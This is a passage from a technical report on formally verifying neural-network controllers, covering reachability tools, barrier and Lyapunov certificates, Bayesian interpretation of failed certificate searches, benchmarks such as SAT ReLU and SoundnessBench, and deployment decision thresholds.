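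The tools avoid much of this growth by using shapes that can turn and bend with the motion. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, sets described by polynomials in a few bounded parameters. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and a bound on the remaining error.

Relaxing the controller adds a second source of error. Suppose the network with two identical units controls the system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.1u, where u is the network's output. Since u is always 0, the state never changes. But if x lies in [−r, r], the triangles allow any u between −r/2 and r/2. A tool that keeps only this range widens the interval for x by 5% at every step. After 50 steps, as many as in the competition's cruise control problem, the interval is more than 11 times its true width.

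A tool can prevent this by tracking how u depends on x. The relaxation allows no error in u at x = r or x = −r, and the error it allows elsewhere is too small to move x out of [−r, r], so the interval never grows. CROWN-Reach tracks this dependence by combining its linear bounds on the network with the Taylor models. It can also split the set of starting states and analyse the parts separately.

Controllers that choose between discrete actions cause another difficulty. In the competition's VerticalCAS problem, networks choose one of nine instructions for a pilot every second. If a reachable set contains states that lead to different instructions, the tool has to follow each instruction, and some may appear only because the set is too large.

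An overlap with the unsafe set is therefore inconclusive, and the tools search separately for real unsafe runs. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously, but the benchmark controllers hold each output until the next sample. Its proofs therefore apply to a slightly different system.

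A barrier or Lyapunov certificate avoids the build-up of error because the verifier never has to follow a trajectory. Two VNN-COMP benchmarks test learned certificates this way. One combines the system, controller and certificate into a single network, and the verifier checks the certificate's conditions over the whole bounded state space. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances of this benchmark, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six.

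The second benchmark has 80 questions about a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor with a neural controller. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. PyRAT found eight of the counterexamples and NNV found nine, but neither proved anything, so on this benchmark their failure to find a proof mostly reflects the limits of the tools rather than a flaw in the controller. The 68 proofs are about a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor's dynamics, and they apply to the aircraft only if the network is accurate enough.

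## How far an inconclusive result should change one's belief

An inconclusive result is evidence about whether a system is safe, but it proves nothing. It is a warning sign if the method certifies almost every safe system, but weak evidence if the method rarely certifies anything, because the method was then likely to fail whether the system was safe or not.

### The update after a failed certificate search

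Let c be the share of safe systems that a method certifies, and assume that the method is sound, so it never certifies an unsafe one. Imagine 1,000 systems that look alike to the engineer, 100 of them unsafe. If c = 0.9, the method certifies 810 of the 900 safe systems and fails to certify the other 90 and all 100 unsafe systems. Of these 190 uncertified systems, 100 are unsafe, so a failure to certify raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to about 53%.

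If c = 0.05, the method certifies only 45 safe systems and fails on 955 systems in all. The probability that an uncertified system is unsafe is then 100/955, or about 10.5%.

In general, a failed search multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1/(1 − c), so an engineer who calls the failure uninformative is claiming that c is close to zero. We derived this formula and the calculations below from Bayes' theorem ourselves, except where we name a source.

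Ren and Zhao's test systems, all of which are safe, give some values of c for barrier certificates:

| Method | c | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| PENBMI, systems with five variables | 27.2% | 13.2% |
| PENBMI, all systems | 36.4% | 14.9% |
| Language model with a sum-of-squares check | 61.0% | 22.2% |

When a search has already failed, a further failure adds less evidence than it would on its own. Suppose a search certifies half of all safe systems at degree 4 and 60% by degree 6. Failing at degree 4 doubles the odds that the system is unsafe. Failing at both degrees multiplies the original odds by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the second failure raises them by a factor of only 1.25.

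How the search failed can matter too. Suppose the solver reports infeasibility for 30% of safe systems and 95% of unsafe ones, and runs into numerical trouble on 10% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones. Infeasibility then roughly triples the odds that the system is unsafe, while numerical trouble halves them. An engineer who knows only the overall failure rate can't make this distinction.

### Adding a search for counterexamples

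Let d be the share of unsafe systems on which a counterexample search finds a real unsafe run. In the example with c = 0.9, take d = 0.8. The counterexample search finds unsafe runs in 80 of the 100 unsafe systems and misses the other 20. The certificate search fails on 90 safe systems. If both searches fail, the probability that the system is unsafe is 20/110, or about 18%, compared with 53% after a failed certificate search alone.

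Two failed searches multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − d)/(1 − c). On an unsafe system the certificate search always fails, so the chance that both fail is 1 − d. On a safe system the counterexample search always fails, so the chance is 1 − c. The formula holds even if the searches tend to struggle with the same systems, because only one of them can succeed on any given system and we never have to multiply their failure rates.

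Two certificate searches can both succeed on the same safe system. If each certifies half of all safe systems, together they may certify anywhere from half to all of them, depending on how many systems both certify.

When d is larger than c, the failure of both searches makes it less likely that the system is unsafe. With d = 0.8 and c = 0.05, that probability falls from the 10% prior to about 2.3%. The certificate search was unlikely to succeed even if the system was safe, but the counterexample search would probably have found an unsafe run if there was one.

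### Measuring c and d where the answers are known

To measure c and d, we need test problems whose answers we know. The creator of SAT ReLU, the benchmark of logic puzzles hidden in networks, built it for this purpose. It contains 50 random puzzles that have a solution, which makes the property false, and 50 that have none. Ladner and colleagues report these results from 2026, among others:

| Tool | True properties proved (of 50) | False properties refuted (of 50) | Left open | False among those left open |
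|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 11 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 51 | 1 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 69 | 22 |

PyRAT's c is 0.78 here, so if we knew only that it had found no proof, a 10% prior that the property is false would rise to 34%. But PyRAT refuted every false property, so every property it left open was true. nnenum left 69 properties open, of which 22 (32%) were false, compared with 50% in the whole benchmark. An inconclusive answer from any of these tools was therefore evidence that the property was true.

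A perfect score does not show that c is exactly 1. If α,β-CROWN's true c were 0.942, it would still prove 50 out of 50 randomly drawn properties about 5% of the time. Near c = 1, a small error in c makes a large difference to the conclusion. With c = 0.942, a failure raises a 10% prior that the property is false to about 66%, but with c = 1, the same failure would prove the property false.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test problems whose counterexamples are hard to find. They trained each network to misclassify planted inputs but resist attacks everywhere else. The network misclassifies the planted inputs only by a small margin, so an attack has little to guide it towards them. They kept only counterexamples that were missed by both a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a standard collection of other attacks. This left 206 counterexamples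 in 26 small networks. In two networks that they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input.

Four verifiers ran in seven configurations, with 100 seconds per property. Of the 61 combinations of configuration and network type that could be tested, 42 found none of the hidden counterexamples. The best combination found 65% of them, and PyRAT found none. On these networks, d was usually zero, and in those cases a search that found nothing was no evidence that the property held.

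The benchmark also tests the assumption that verifiers are sound. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 properties as proved even though they have planted counterexamples, including 19 of the 20 such properties for vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also wrongly reported properties as proved for networks with average pooling, because a library they share mishandled some pooling layers. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

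If a method certifies a share c of safe systems and wrongly certifies a share u of unsafe ones, a failure to certify multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − u)/(1 − c). When u is small, this is almost the same as the factor of 1/(1 − c) for a method that never certifies an unsafe system. Success changes more, because it now multiplies the odds by u/c instead of reducing them to zero. With c = 0.9 and u = 0.01, a certificate lowers a 10% prior probability that the system is unsafe to about 0.12%.

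Most benchmarks have no known answers, so they give only a range for c. For example, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 vision transformer properties open in 2026. Its c is 61.5% if all 200 are true, and higher if some of the 77 are false. ACT's results list all 200 as proved, which would put α,β-CROWN's c at 61.5%, but those results may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues recount that a similar result from Marabou on a vision transformer benchmark in 2023 turned out to be unsound.

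### Why measured rates may not carry over

The share of a tool's inconclusive results that are on false properties can vary widely between benchmarks. On a 2026 version of SoundnessBench with 60 properties, PyRAT proved 14 and refuted 7, leaving 39 open. α,β-CROWN produced accepted counterexamples for 45 of the 60, so at least 38 of PyRAT's 39 open properties were false. On SAT ReLU, none of PyRAT's open properties was false. PyRAT's "unknown" was therefore strong evidence of a violation on SoundnessBench and strong evidence against one on SAT ReLU.

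A verifier's success rate on safe systems, c, can vary widely between benchmarks. PyRAT proved all 139 true properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks but none of the 68 true properties of the quadrotor's Lyapunov function. An average over these benchmarks would tell an engineer little about a new controller. The relevant c is the success rate on safe systems that resemble the new one in size, structure and everything else the engineer knows about it.

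Even the way a network is written can matter. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. We can see how this is possible from a unit whose input z is always positive, so that it simply outputs z. For any number t,

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

If t lies within the range of z, this replaces one stable unit with two unstable ones. This doesn't change whether the property is true, but a verifier may now fail to prove it.

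Benchmark designers also choose problems for their difficulty, which distorts the rates. In one 2026 benchmark of image classifiers, 36 of the 60 properties were included because α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds on them or had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63%, although it had settled 95% of the 60,000 properties they were drawn from. The competition's shorter time limit explains part of this difference.

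For a learned system, the engineer has to consider how the network was trained. A network trained to resist a particular attack may have counterexamples that the attack misses, so d can be much lower than on other networks. But when Zhou and colleagues trained only against the newest attack at each step, as ordinary adversarial training does, no planted counterexample stayed hidden. To hide them, they had to train against attacks saved from many earlier steps.

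Training a network to pass a verifier tends to raise c, because more safe networks become easy to prove safe. If the verifier is sound, a certificate is still a proof, and a failure after such training is stronger evidence than usual that the network is unsafe. But if the verifier has a bug, training may find networks that pass only because of it, so the engineer should check the certificate with a separate tool.

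### A single system has no obvious reference class

The rates c and d describe groups of systems, but the engineer has a single system, which is either safe or unsafe. That system belongs to many groups, such as quadrotor controllers, ReLU networks with 275 parameters, and products of the same design team. Each group may have different rates, and Bayes' theorem does not determine which group's rates to use.

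Engineers who certify conventional software face the same problem. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that the purpose of software assurance is to justify confidence that a program has no faults. They express this confidence as a probability and suggest asking certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives in the aviation standard DO-178C would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They also suggest counting how many such systems have been in use without failing in this way. They acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses.

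We can ask a similar question about a failed search. Out of 100 controllers designed and trained like this one, on which the same two searches found nothing, how many can reach an unsafe state? To answer, the engineer has to name a group of controllers, and other people can criticize that choice, although the question doesn't determine which group is correct. Earlier versions of the same product are an obvious candidate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use experience with previous similar systems, or with the same vehicle before a software change.

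The engineer can also avoid committing to one exact number by using conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies to road tests. A full Bayesian analysis requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and when tests show few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities chosen. With the conservative method, the engineer states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

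For example, suppose the engineer starts with that belief and wants to be 95% confident that the system fails on at most 1 in 100 demands. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to work. The least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability at a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and 20% just above 1 in 100. After n demands without a failure, the confidence is

0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ),

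which reaches 95% at n = 173. A classical test that uses no prior belief needs 299 demands. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about autonomous vehicles, where prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. But the least favourable prior also shows when testing does not help. If the goal were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the confidence would stay at 80% however many demands succeeded, because all the probability could lie at or just above that rate.

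The odds of "unsafe" after two empty searches rise with the prior and with c, and fall with d. An engineer who has only ranges for these values can therefore calculate the worst case from the highest prior, the highest c and the lowest d. If the prior is between 5% and 20%, c between 0.5 and 0.9, and d between 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of "unsafe" is anywhere from 2% to 56%. With such wide ranges, the engineer needs better information about c and d before concluding much from the failure.

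### "Unsafe" does not say how often or how badly

A system counts as unsafe even if only one starting state in a million leads to danger, and even if the danger is minor. An 18% probability that the system is unsafe could therefore mean very different levels of risk.

Rushby and colleagues deal with severity by counting only faults that could cause failures of the severity in question. An engineer can likewise define several unsafe sets, such as any collision and a collision above a certain speed, and update the probability for each separately.

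They deal with frequency by adding a second number. Let p be the probability that the software has no relevant faults, and let q be the probability that faulty software fails on a given demand. The overall probability of failure on a demand is (1 − p)q, and the probability of surviving n independent demands is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

If the system is 18% likely to be unsafe and an unsafe system fails once in 10,000 demands, the probability of surviving 1,000 demands is 98.3%. Over 100,000 demands it falls to about 82%, but it can't fall below 82% because there is an 82% chance that the system is safe and never fails.

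The value of q is usually unknown, but past operation limits how bad it can be. Rushby and colleagues cite a proof that the least favourable prior for q puts all its probability on a single value. We can use this to find the worst case for a system that has survived r demands and must survive r more. Let x = (1 − q)ʳ, the chance that a faulty system survives r demands. The probability of surviving the next r is

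(p + (1 − p)x²)/(p + (1 − p)x).

The smallest value of this probability, over all possible x, is 2√p/(1 + √p), or about 95% for p = 0.82. The worst case is an intermediate q, because a very high q would probably have caused a failure already and a very low q is unlikely to cause one soon. The bound holds only if past demands are representative of future ones and the engineer does not count runs that have already contributed to d.

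A counterexample search that finds nothing also makes it likely that any failures the system has are rare. A search with 1,000 random runs almost always finds a failure that occurs once in 100 runs, but it has only a 1% chance of finding one that occurs once in 100,000. Rare failures can still be harmful, because a large fleet may meet the same rare conditions many times.

For some systems, asking whether a component is perfect is more useful than estimating its failure rate. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a two-channel system that fails only if both channels fail. Channel A is complex and presumed to have faults, while channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect. We can't multiply the two channels' failure rates, because a demand that is difficult for A may also be difficult for B. But B's perfection does not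 vary from one demand to the next, so the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most A's failure rate times the probability that B is imperfect. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* that this bound treats both numbers as known. An engineer who is unsure of both also has to consider whether one mistaken assumption could make both too low.

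Perfection may still be too strong a claim, even for a simple channel. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is so small that in practice it hardly differs from a perfect one. For a failed certificate search, the corresponding question is whether the system's failure rate exceeds some very low limit. The engineer would then need to know how often the search succeeds on systems below that limit, including any that are technically unsafe, which a sound method can never certify.

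## Which computation to try next

After a failed search, the engineer can improve the search, look for an unsafe run, claim less or change the system. The cheap checks should come first, because they can make the expensive ones unnecessary:

1. Check the solver's report. Rescaling the variables and testing the dual solution in exact arithmetic usually takes little time, and a false report of infeasibility would mislead every later step.
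2. Look for a starting state in the dual solution and simulate the system from it. A real unsafe run ends the search for a certificate.
3. Run falsification for a fixed time, since an unsafe system has no certificate in any template.
4. If nothing turns up, enlarge the search, weaken the claim or change the system.

Whether falsification should come before a larger certificate search depends on how long each takes and how likely each is to succeed. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe. Let c again be the search's success rate on safe systems, now for the larger search, and d falsification's success rate on unsafe ones. Starting with falsification makes the larger search unnecessary with probability pd, while starting with the larger search makes falsification unnecessary with probability (1 − p)c. Falsification should therefore go first if it takes less than pd/((1 − p)c) times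 as long as the larger search. With p = 0.1, d = 0.8 and c = 0.5, this ratio is about 0.18, so falsification should go before a ten-hour search if it takes less than about 1.8 hours.

The results of these checks also help with the choice in step 4:

| What the engineer finds | What to try next |
|---|---|
| A run goes well into the unsafe set | Change the system, or exclude the starting states that lead there |
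| The worst run almost touches the unsafe set | Weaken the claim or change the system |
| Runs stay far away, but no function in the template meets the conditions even at a finite list of states | Change the template or the conditions |
| Runs stay far away, and a candidate passes at every sampled state but has no proof | Raise the degree of the multipliers or use another checker |
| The solver stops with numerical trouble | Rescale the problem or apply facial reduction |

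### Finding the condition that blocks the proof

A plain report of infeasibility does not identify the condition that caused it. To find that condition, the engineer can add slack variables, which measure how far each condition has to be relaxed, and have the solver minimize them.

Take x′ = −x again, with starting set [−1, 1], unsafe set [1.5, 2] and straight lines as the template, but now let X = [−2, 2]. We require

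- B ≤ s at every starting state,
- B ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
- ∇B·f ≤ r at every state in X.

The 1 in the second condition keeps the solver from reducing the slacks by shrinking B. If we set r = 0, only constants remain and s has to be 1, so B doesn't separate the two sets. If we set s = 0, the smallest possible r is 4, with B = 2x − 2. A straight line can therefore separate the sets, but the rate condition blocks the proof. B rises only where x is negative, which suggests trying a function that slopes the other way there, such as x² − 1.

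The slack from the failed search also guarantees safety for a limited time. B starts at or below 0, rises at a rate of at most 4, and has to reach 1 before the system is unsafe, so the system is safe for the first 0.25 units of time.

The size of a slack depends on the units, so r would be a thousand times smaller if we measured time in milliseconds instead of seconds. Setting one slack to zero at a time is more informative than comparing the slacks' values.

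### Raising the degree

The most common response to a failed search is to raise the degree, but the cost grows quickly. For n variables and a polynomial of degree 2d, the sum-of-squares matrix has one row for each monomial of degree up to d, which makes (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. For ten variables, this gives

| Degree of the polynomial | Rows in the matrix | Coefficients to match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 1,001 |
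| 6 | 286 | 8,008 |
| 8 | 1,001 | 43,758 |

At each step, a standard interior-point solver solves a system of linear equations with one equation per coefficient. If that system is dense, storing it at degree 8 takes about 15 gigabytes, and solving it takes about 160 times as much work as at degree 6. The table lists the degree of the polynomial being tested, which can be higher than the degree of B. If f is cubic, the rate of change of a quartic B has degree 6, so the search already needs 286 rows.

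Symmetry can shrink the computation without changing whether a certificate exists. Suppose the problem stays the same when we flip the sign of any one variable. Averaging a certificate over all combinations of sign flips then gives another certificate that contains only even powers, so we can restrict the search to those. The matrix splits into separate blocks, and at degree 8 the largest block has 66 rows, compared with 1,001 for the full matrix.

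Sparsity helps when each variable interacts with only a few others. If the ten variables form a chain and every term involves at most three consecutive variables, eight matrices with 35 rows each can replace the one with 1,001. Splitting the matrix this way imposes a stricter condition, so the sparse search may fail where the full one would succeed.

### Other templates and exact lifting

If a higher degree costs too much or doesn't help, the engineer can use a different kind of function. Rational functions are a small change if we fix the denominator. For B = p/q with q positive, the rate condition becomes

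q(∇p·f) − p(∇q·f) ≤ 0,

which is linear in the unknown coefficients of p. The search is still a semidefinite program, and a suitable q, such as a power of 1 + ‖x‖², allows functions that no polynomial can match far from the origin.

Piecewise functions can change sharply at a boundary, and neural networks can take almost any shape, but both are harder to search for or check. How well a neural template works also depends on the number of variables in the system. FOSSIL 2.0, a tool that trains a network and checks it with an SMT solver, found certificates for 95.2% of Ren and Zhao's test systems with two variables but only 24.3% of those with five.

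Sometimes the equations are the obstacle. Robot models usually contain sines and cosines, but a sum-of-squares search needs polynomials. One solution is to divide the range of angles into sectors and approximate the sine and cosine in each, with a bound on the error. Another is polynomial lifting, which treats them as extra variables. A simple wheeled robot moves at speed v in the direction θ and turns at rate ω, so

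x₁′ = v cos θ, x₂′ = v sin θ, θ′ = ω.

If we write c for cos θ and s for sin θ, the equations become

x₁′ = cv, x₂′ = sv, c′ = −sω, s′ = cω, with c² + s² = 1.

These are polynomial and exact, and if nothing else depends on θ, we can drop θ. Lifting is less exact for other functions. For example, if y stands for eˣ, the constraint y ≥ 0 also allows pairs of x and y that never occur, and the certificate has to cover those pairs too.

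*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a vehicle and a small multirotor aircraft that had to avoid a round obstacle. For the vehicle, the lifted search certified 55.9% of the sampled states in 5.9 minutes, while the search with 16 sectors certified 51.1% in 32.8 minutes. For the aircraft, the lifted search certified 56.0% in 114 minutes, and the sector search certified 51.9% in 170 minutes. Lifting added one variable but replaced 64 separate rate conditions with one.

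### Looser conditions

The engineer can also keep the template and loosen the conditions. One option that takes little computation is to try the earlier condition ∇B·f ≤ λB with several fixed values of λ. Wu, Feng and colleagues list several other relaxed conditions, including some that use more than one function, in *Generalizing SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis to Unbounded Domains by Dropping Archimedean Condition*.

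For systems that move in discrete steps, a k-inductive certificate may rise on a single step as long as it doesn't rise over k steps. For example, the system that sends (x, y) to (2y, x/4) can double the distance from the origin in one step, but it always halves that distance over two steps. Suppose the system starts in the unit disc and states with x² + y² ≥ 5 are unsafe. The function x² + y² − 1 is not an ordinary certificate because it can rise on one step. It still proves safety with k = 2, because it never rises over two steps and we can check directly that the first step from the disc stays within distance 2 of the origin. An ordinary certificate also exists, but it needs an ellipse, x² + 4y² − 4.

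Interpolation-inspired certificates use a sequence of functions instead of one. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) introduces them for systems with random noise. An ordinary certificate for such a system is a nonnegative function that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and at most η on the starting set, and whose expected value never rises. The probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is then at most η.

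Their example halves the state at each step and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.05. It starts in [2, 2.3], the unsafe set is [1.6, 1.9], and the state stops moving if the next step would take it outside [0, 3]. The search for the best ordinary certificate proved these safety probabilities:

| Degree | Certified probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.108 |
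| 10 | 0.389 |

The system is almost certainly safe, so the low numbers come from the template. The first step takes the state to between about 1 and 1.15, and the noise would have to exceed nine standard deviations to bring it back to 1.6. But B has to drop from 1 to η between 1.9 and 2, and its average value at the next state, near 1, can't exceed its current value, which is hard for a low-degree polynomial to satisfy at the same time.

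A certificate can use two functions instead of one, with B₀ covering the starting set and B₁ covering everything after the first step. The expected value of B₁ at the next state must be at most αB₀ at the current one. B₁ must never rise on average, but B₀ may. In Oumer and colleagues' solution, B₀ is about 0.5 at x = 2 and about 29 at x = 1, which would disqualify it as an ordinary certificate, while B₁ is only about 0.15 at x = 1. With α = 0.7 and η = 0.506, the pair proves a safety probability of 1 − η(1 + α), or about 0.14.

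Three cubic functions raised this to 0.27. Combining the sequence with k-induction gave 0.395 with three cubics and 0.495 with four, both better than a single polynomial of degree 10. On a predator–prey model for which the ordinary search had found nothing up to degree 8, two functions of degree 5 proved a safety probability of 0.856 in 14 seconds.

### Candidates proposed by AI

An AI system can propose a complete formula for B, so the solver only has to check it. Fixing B also makes some non-convex searches convex, because B is no longer an unknown that multiplies other unknowns.

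Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) tried an early version of this idea in *Global Lyapunov functions*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to turn a system's equations into a Lyapunov function. They made the training data by choosing a random function V and then constructing a system whose trajectories never increase V. They tested the best model on 60,412 random polynomial systems with two to five variables. It found a Lyapunov function for 10.1% of them, compared with 0.7% for a sum-of-squares search and 2.1% for the best of three other AI tools. Many of these systems may be unstable, so the success rate on stable systems could be much higher.

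Ren and Zhao's language model for barrier certificates, from August 2026, was well ahead of PENBMI, the sum-of-squares baseline, but only slightly ahead of FOSSIL 2.0, at 61.0% against 58.7%. The comparison changes with the number of variables:

| Variables | PENBMI | FOSSIL 2.0 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 95.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 73.9% | 61.6% |
| 4 | 24.8% | 41.7% | 50.8% |
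| 5 | 27.2% | 24.3% | 50.0% |

Ren and Zhao built their test systems the same way as their training systems, so the model may do worse on systems that arise in practice. Alfarano and colleagues tested for this problem on random systems that a sum-of-squares solver had already solved. A model trained only on backward-built systems solved 73% of them. Adding 300 easier examples to the million in its training set raised this to 83%.

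The proposer doesn't have to be reliable if the checker is sound, because the proof depends only on the formula and a wrong proposal wastes only the time it takes to reject it. If each proposal has an independent 2% chance of being right, 50 proposals will include at least one correct one 64% of the time.

An unsound checker becomes more dangerous as the number of proposals grows. If the system is unsafe, every proposal is wrong. A checker that independently accepts each wrong proposal with probability 1 in 1,000 then has a 63% chance of accepting at least one after 1,000 proposals. Cao and colleagues rechecked the 19 certificates that five existing tools had produced for their benchmark, without the tolerances and exceptions that some of the tools allow. Only 11 passed. Four of the seven certificates from one tool that relied on a numerical sum-of-squares check failed.

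Sound checkers can also fail to confirm correct candidates. When Alfarano and colleagues tested functions known to be correct, their sum-of-squares checker timed out on 10.4% with a ten-minute limit and on 4.7% with a one-hour limit. The engineer should therefore try another checker before discarding a candidate whose check times out.

### Weakening the claim

If the original claim is false or has almost no margin, a weaker claim may still be useful. The simplest way to weaken the claim is to shrink the starting set. In the earlier cubic example with an uncertain coefficient, starting at 0.9 is unsafe for some allowed coefficients, but starting at 0.8 is safe for all of them. The engineer then has to make sure the real system never starts outside the certified set. Before giving up any starting states, splitting the set and searching for a separate certificate for each part is worth trying,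 because certificates for all the parts together prove as much as one certificate for the whole set.

A smaller starting set doesn't always help. For x′ = x² − x³ with starting set [−1, 0] and unsafe set [0.5, 1], every trajectory that starts below 0 converges to 0. B must be positive at 0 for the reason given earlier, and it can't increase along a trajectory, so it must be positive at every starting state. Removing the states near 0 therefore doesn't make a certificate possible. Adding a time limit does, because a time-dependent certificate exists for any fixed limit.

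In random systems, a deadline lets the expected value of B rise slightly at each step. If B is at most η on the starting set and its expected value rises by at most r per step, then, as Amorese and Lahijanian explain in *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2025), the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least

1 − (η + Kr).

With η = 0.01 and r = 0.001, this gives 98% for K = 10 steps and 89% for K = 100, but proves nothing from K = 990 on. η acts as a slack variable for the starting condition, and r acts as one for the rate condition. If Kr is much larger than η, shortening the deadline will help more than shrinking the starting set.

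The guarantee from a probability bound depends on the noise model used to compute it. A low bound is also only weak evidence of danger, as the example with a certified probability of 0.006 shows.

### Changing the system

If the system is unsafe, or if its design makes a proof too difficult, the engineer can change the controller. Chaubey and colleagues search for a barrier and a controller together by alternating between the two. Each new barrier must certify at least the states that the previous one did.

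The engineer can also keep the original controller and add a safety filter, which replaces each command with the closest one that meets the barrier condition. A conservative certificate then reduces performance. In 500 simulated runs of the vehicle, the filter based on sectors kept every run safe, but only 92 reached their goal. With the lifted certificate, all 500 were safe and reached the goal. For the aircraft the difference was small, at 366 of 443 runs with sectors and 386 with the lifted certificate.

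The better performance came with a drop in the median closest distance between the vehicle and the obstacle, from 31 centimetres to about 1 millimetre. A real vehicle that differed slightly from the model could hit the obstacle, so an engineer would want to enlarge the obstacle in the model before using this filter. The simulations also used a numerical estimate, rather than a proved bound, of how far the barrier's value could fall between commands.

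An engineer can train a neural network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces errors in the network's actual outputs. This training also reduces the worst error that the relaxation allows, so it favours networks with tight relaxations, as in the earlier digit-recognition experiments.

This training limits what the network can represent. A ReLU unit whose input never changes sign is easy to verify, but it is also linear. A network that computes |x| between −1 and 1 needs a unit that switches at zero. If training removed every unit that switches, the network could compute only a straight line, and the best one, the constant 1/2, is wrong by 1/2 at x = −1, 0 and 1. The engineer can usually weight accuracy against ease of verification during training, and has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a proof.

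After any such change, the engineer has to repeat the falsification, because earlier simulations tested a different system.

### When to stop

An engineer can always try one more template, so it helps to estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed. The earlier search certifies 50% of safe systems at degree 4 and 60% by degree 6. Suppose it certifies 62% by degree 8, and that 10% of all systems are unsafe. After a failure at degree 4, degree 6 has a 16% chance of success. If that fails too, degree 8 has only a 4% chance, and with ten variables it can take about 160 times as much work as degree 6. Unless the proof is very valuable, another branch is a better use of the time.

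Giving the same solver more time often adds little. Cao and colleagues gave SMT solvers 81 certificates that their full method had already verified. The solvers confirmed 58 with 30 seconds per condition and only 59 with 900 seconds, so the others needed a different checker. Repeating a failed attempt without new information is also inefficient. When the language model was told only that its Lean proofs had failed, it repaired 1 of 26 proofs. When it was also given error details and suggested lemmas, it repaired 21.

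Each attempt gives the engineer more information if the solver computes the best bound on how close the system comes to danger, rather than only whether a certificate exists. If this bound improves steadily with the degree, another increase may be worthwhile. If it has stopped improving but is still far from the worst simulated run, a different template or looser conditions are more promising. Once the bound nearly matches the worst run, a better search can barely improve the bound, and only a weaker claim or a different system can help.

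The engineer should set a time limit before starting and record every template, degree, condition and solver setting tried. Without that record, nobody can estimate how often the same set of searches would fail on a safe system.

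## Deciding on deployment without a certificate

When the time limit runs out without a certificate, someone has to decide whether to deploy the system anyway. The decision depends on how likely the system is to be unsafe and how much harm it could do.

### A threshold for deployment

Suppose deployment brings a benefit B if the system is safe and a loss L if it is unsafe, while keeping the system out of use brings neither. (In this section, B is the benefit, not a barrier certificate.) If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, the average value of deployment is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive only if

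p < B/(B + L).

If L = 4B, the threshold is 20%. If L = 100B, it is about 1%.

We can apply both thresholds to the earlier examples, which started from a 10% probability that the system is unsafe:

| Evidence | Probability of "unsafe" | L = 4B | L = 100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | Deploy | Don't deploy |
| Certificate search fails, c = 0.05 | 10.5% | Deploy | Don't deploy |
| Certificate search fails, c = 0.9 | 53% | Don't deploy | Don't deploy |
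| The same, and a counterexample search with d = 0.8 finds nothing | 18% | Deploy | Don't deploy |

With L = 4B, a failed search changes the decision only if the search method certifies most safe systems and nobody has looked for counterexamples. If someone then looks and finds none, the decision changes back. With L = 100B, a failed search doesn't change the decision, because the probability that the system is unsafe was already too high to deploy. The search is still worth running because, with c = 0.9, it has an 81% chance of producing a certificate, which would justify deployment.

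At the stricter threshold, a failed search can change the deployment decision only if the prior is below 1%. With c = 0.9, a failed search raises a prior of 0.5% to 4.8%, which is enough to stop deployment. With c = 0.05, the probability rises only to 0.53%.

The engineer can also wait and search again. With an 18% probability of "unsafe" and L = 4B, immediate deployment is worth only 0.09B on average. Suppose another search would certify half of the safe systems that the earlier search missed. The new search then succeeds 41% of the time, and the engineer deploys and gains B. If it fails, the probability of "unsafe" rises to 31% and the engineer doesn't deploy. Waiting is therefore worth 0.41B, which is better than deploying immediately unless the delay reduces that value by more than about 0.32B.

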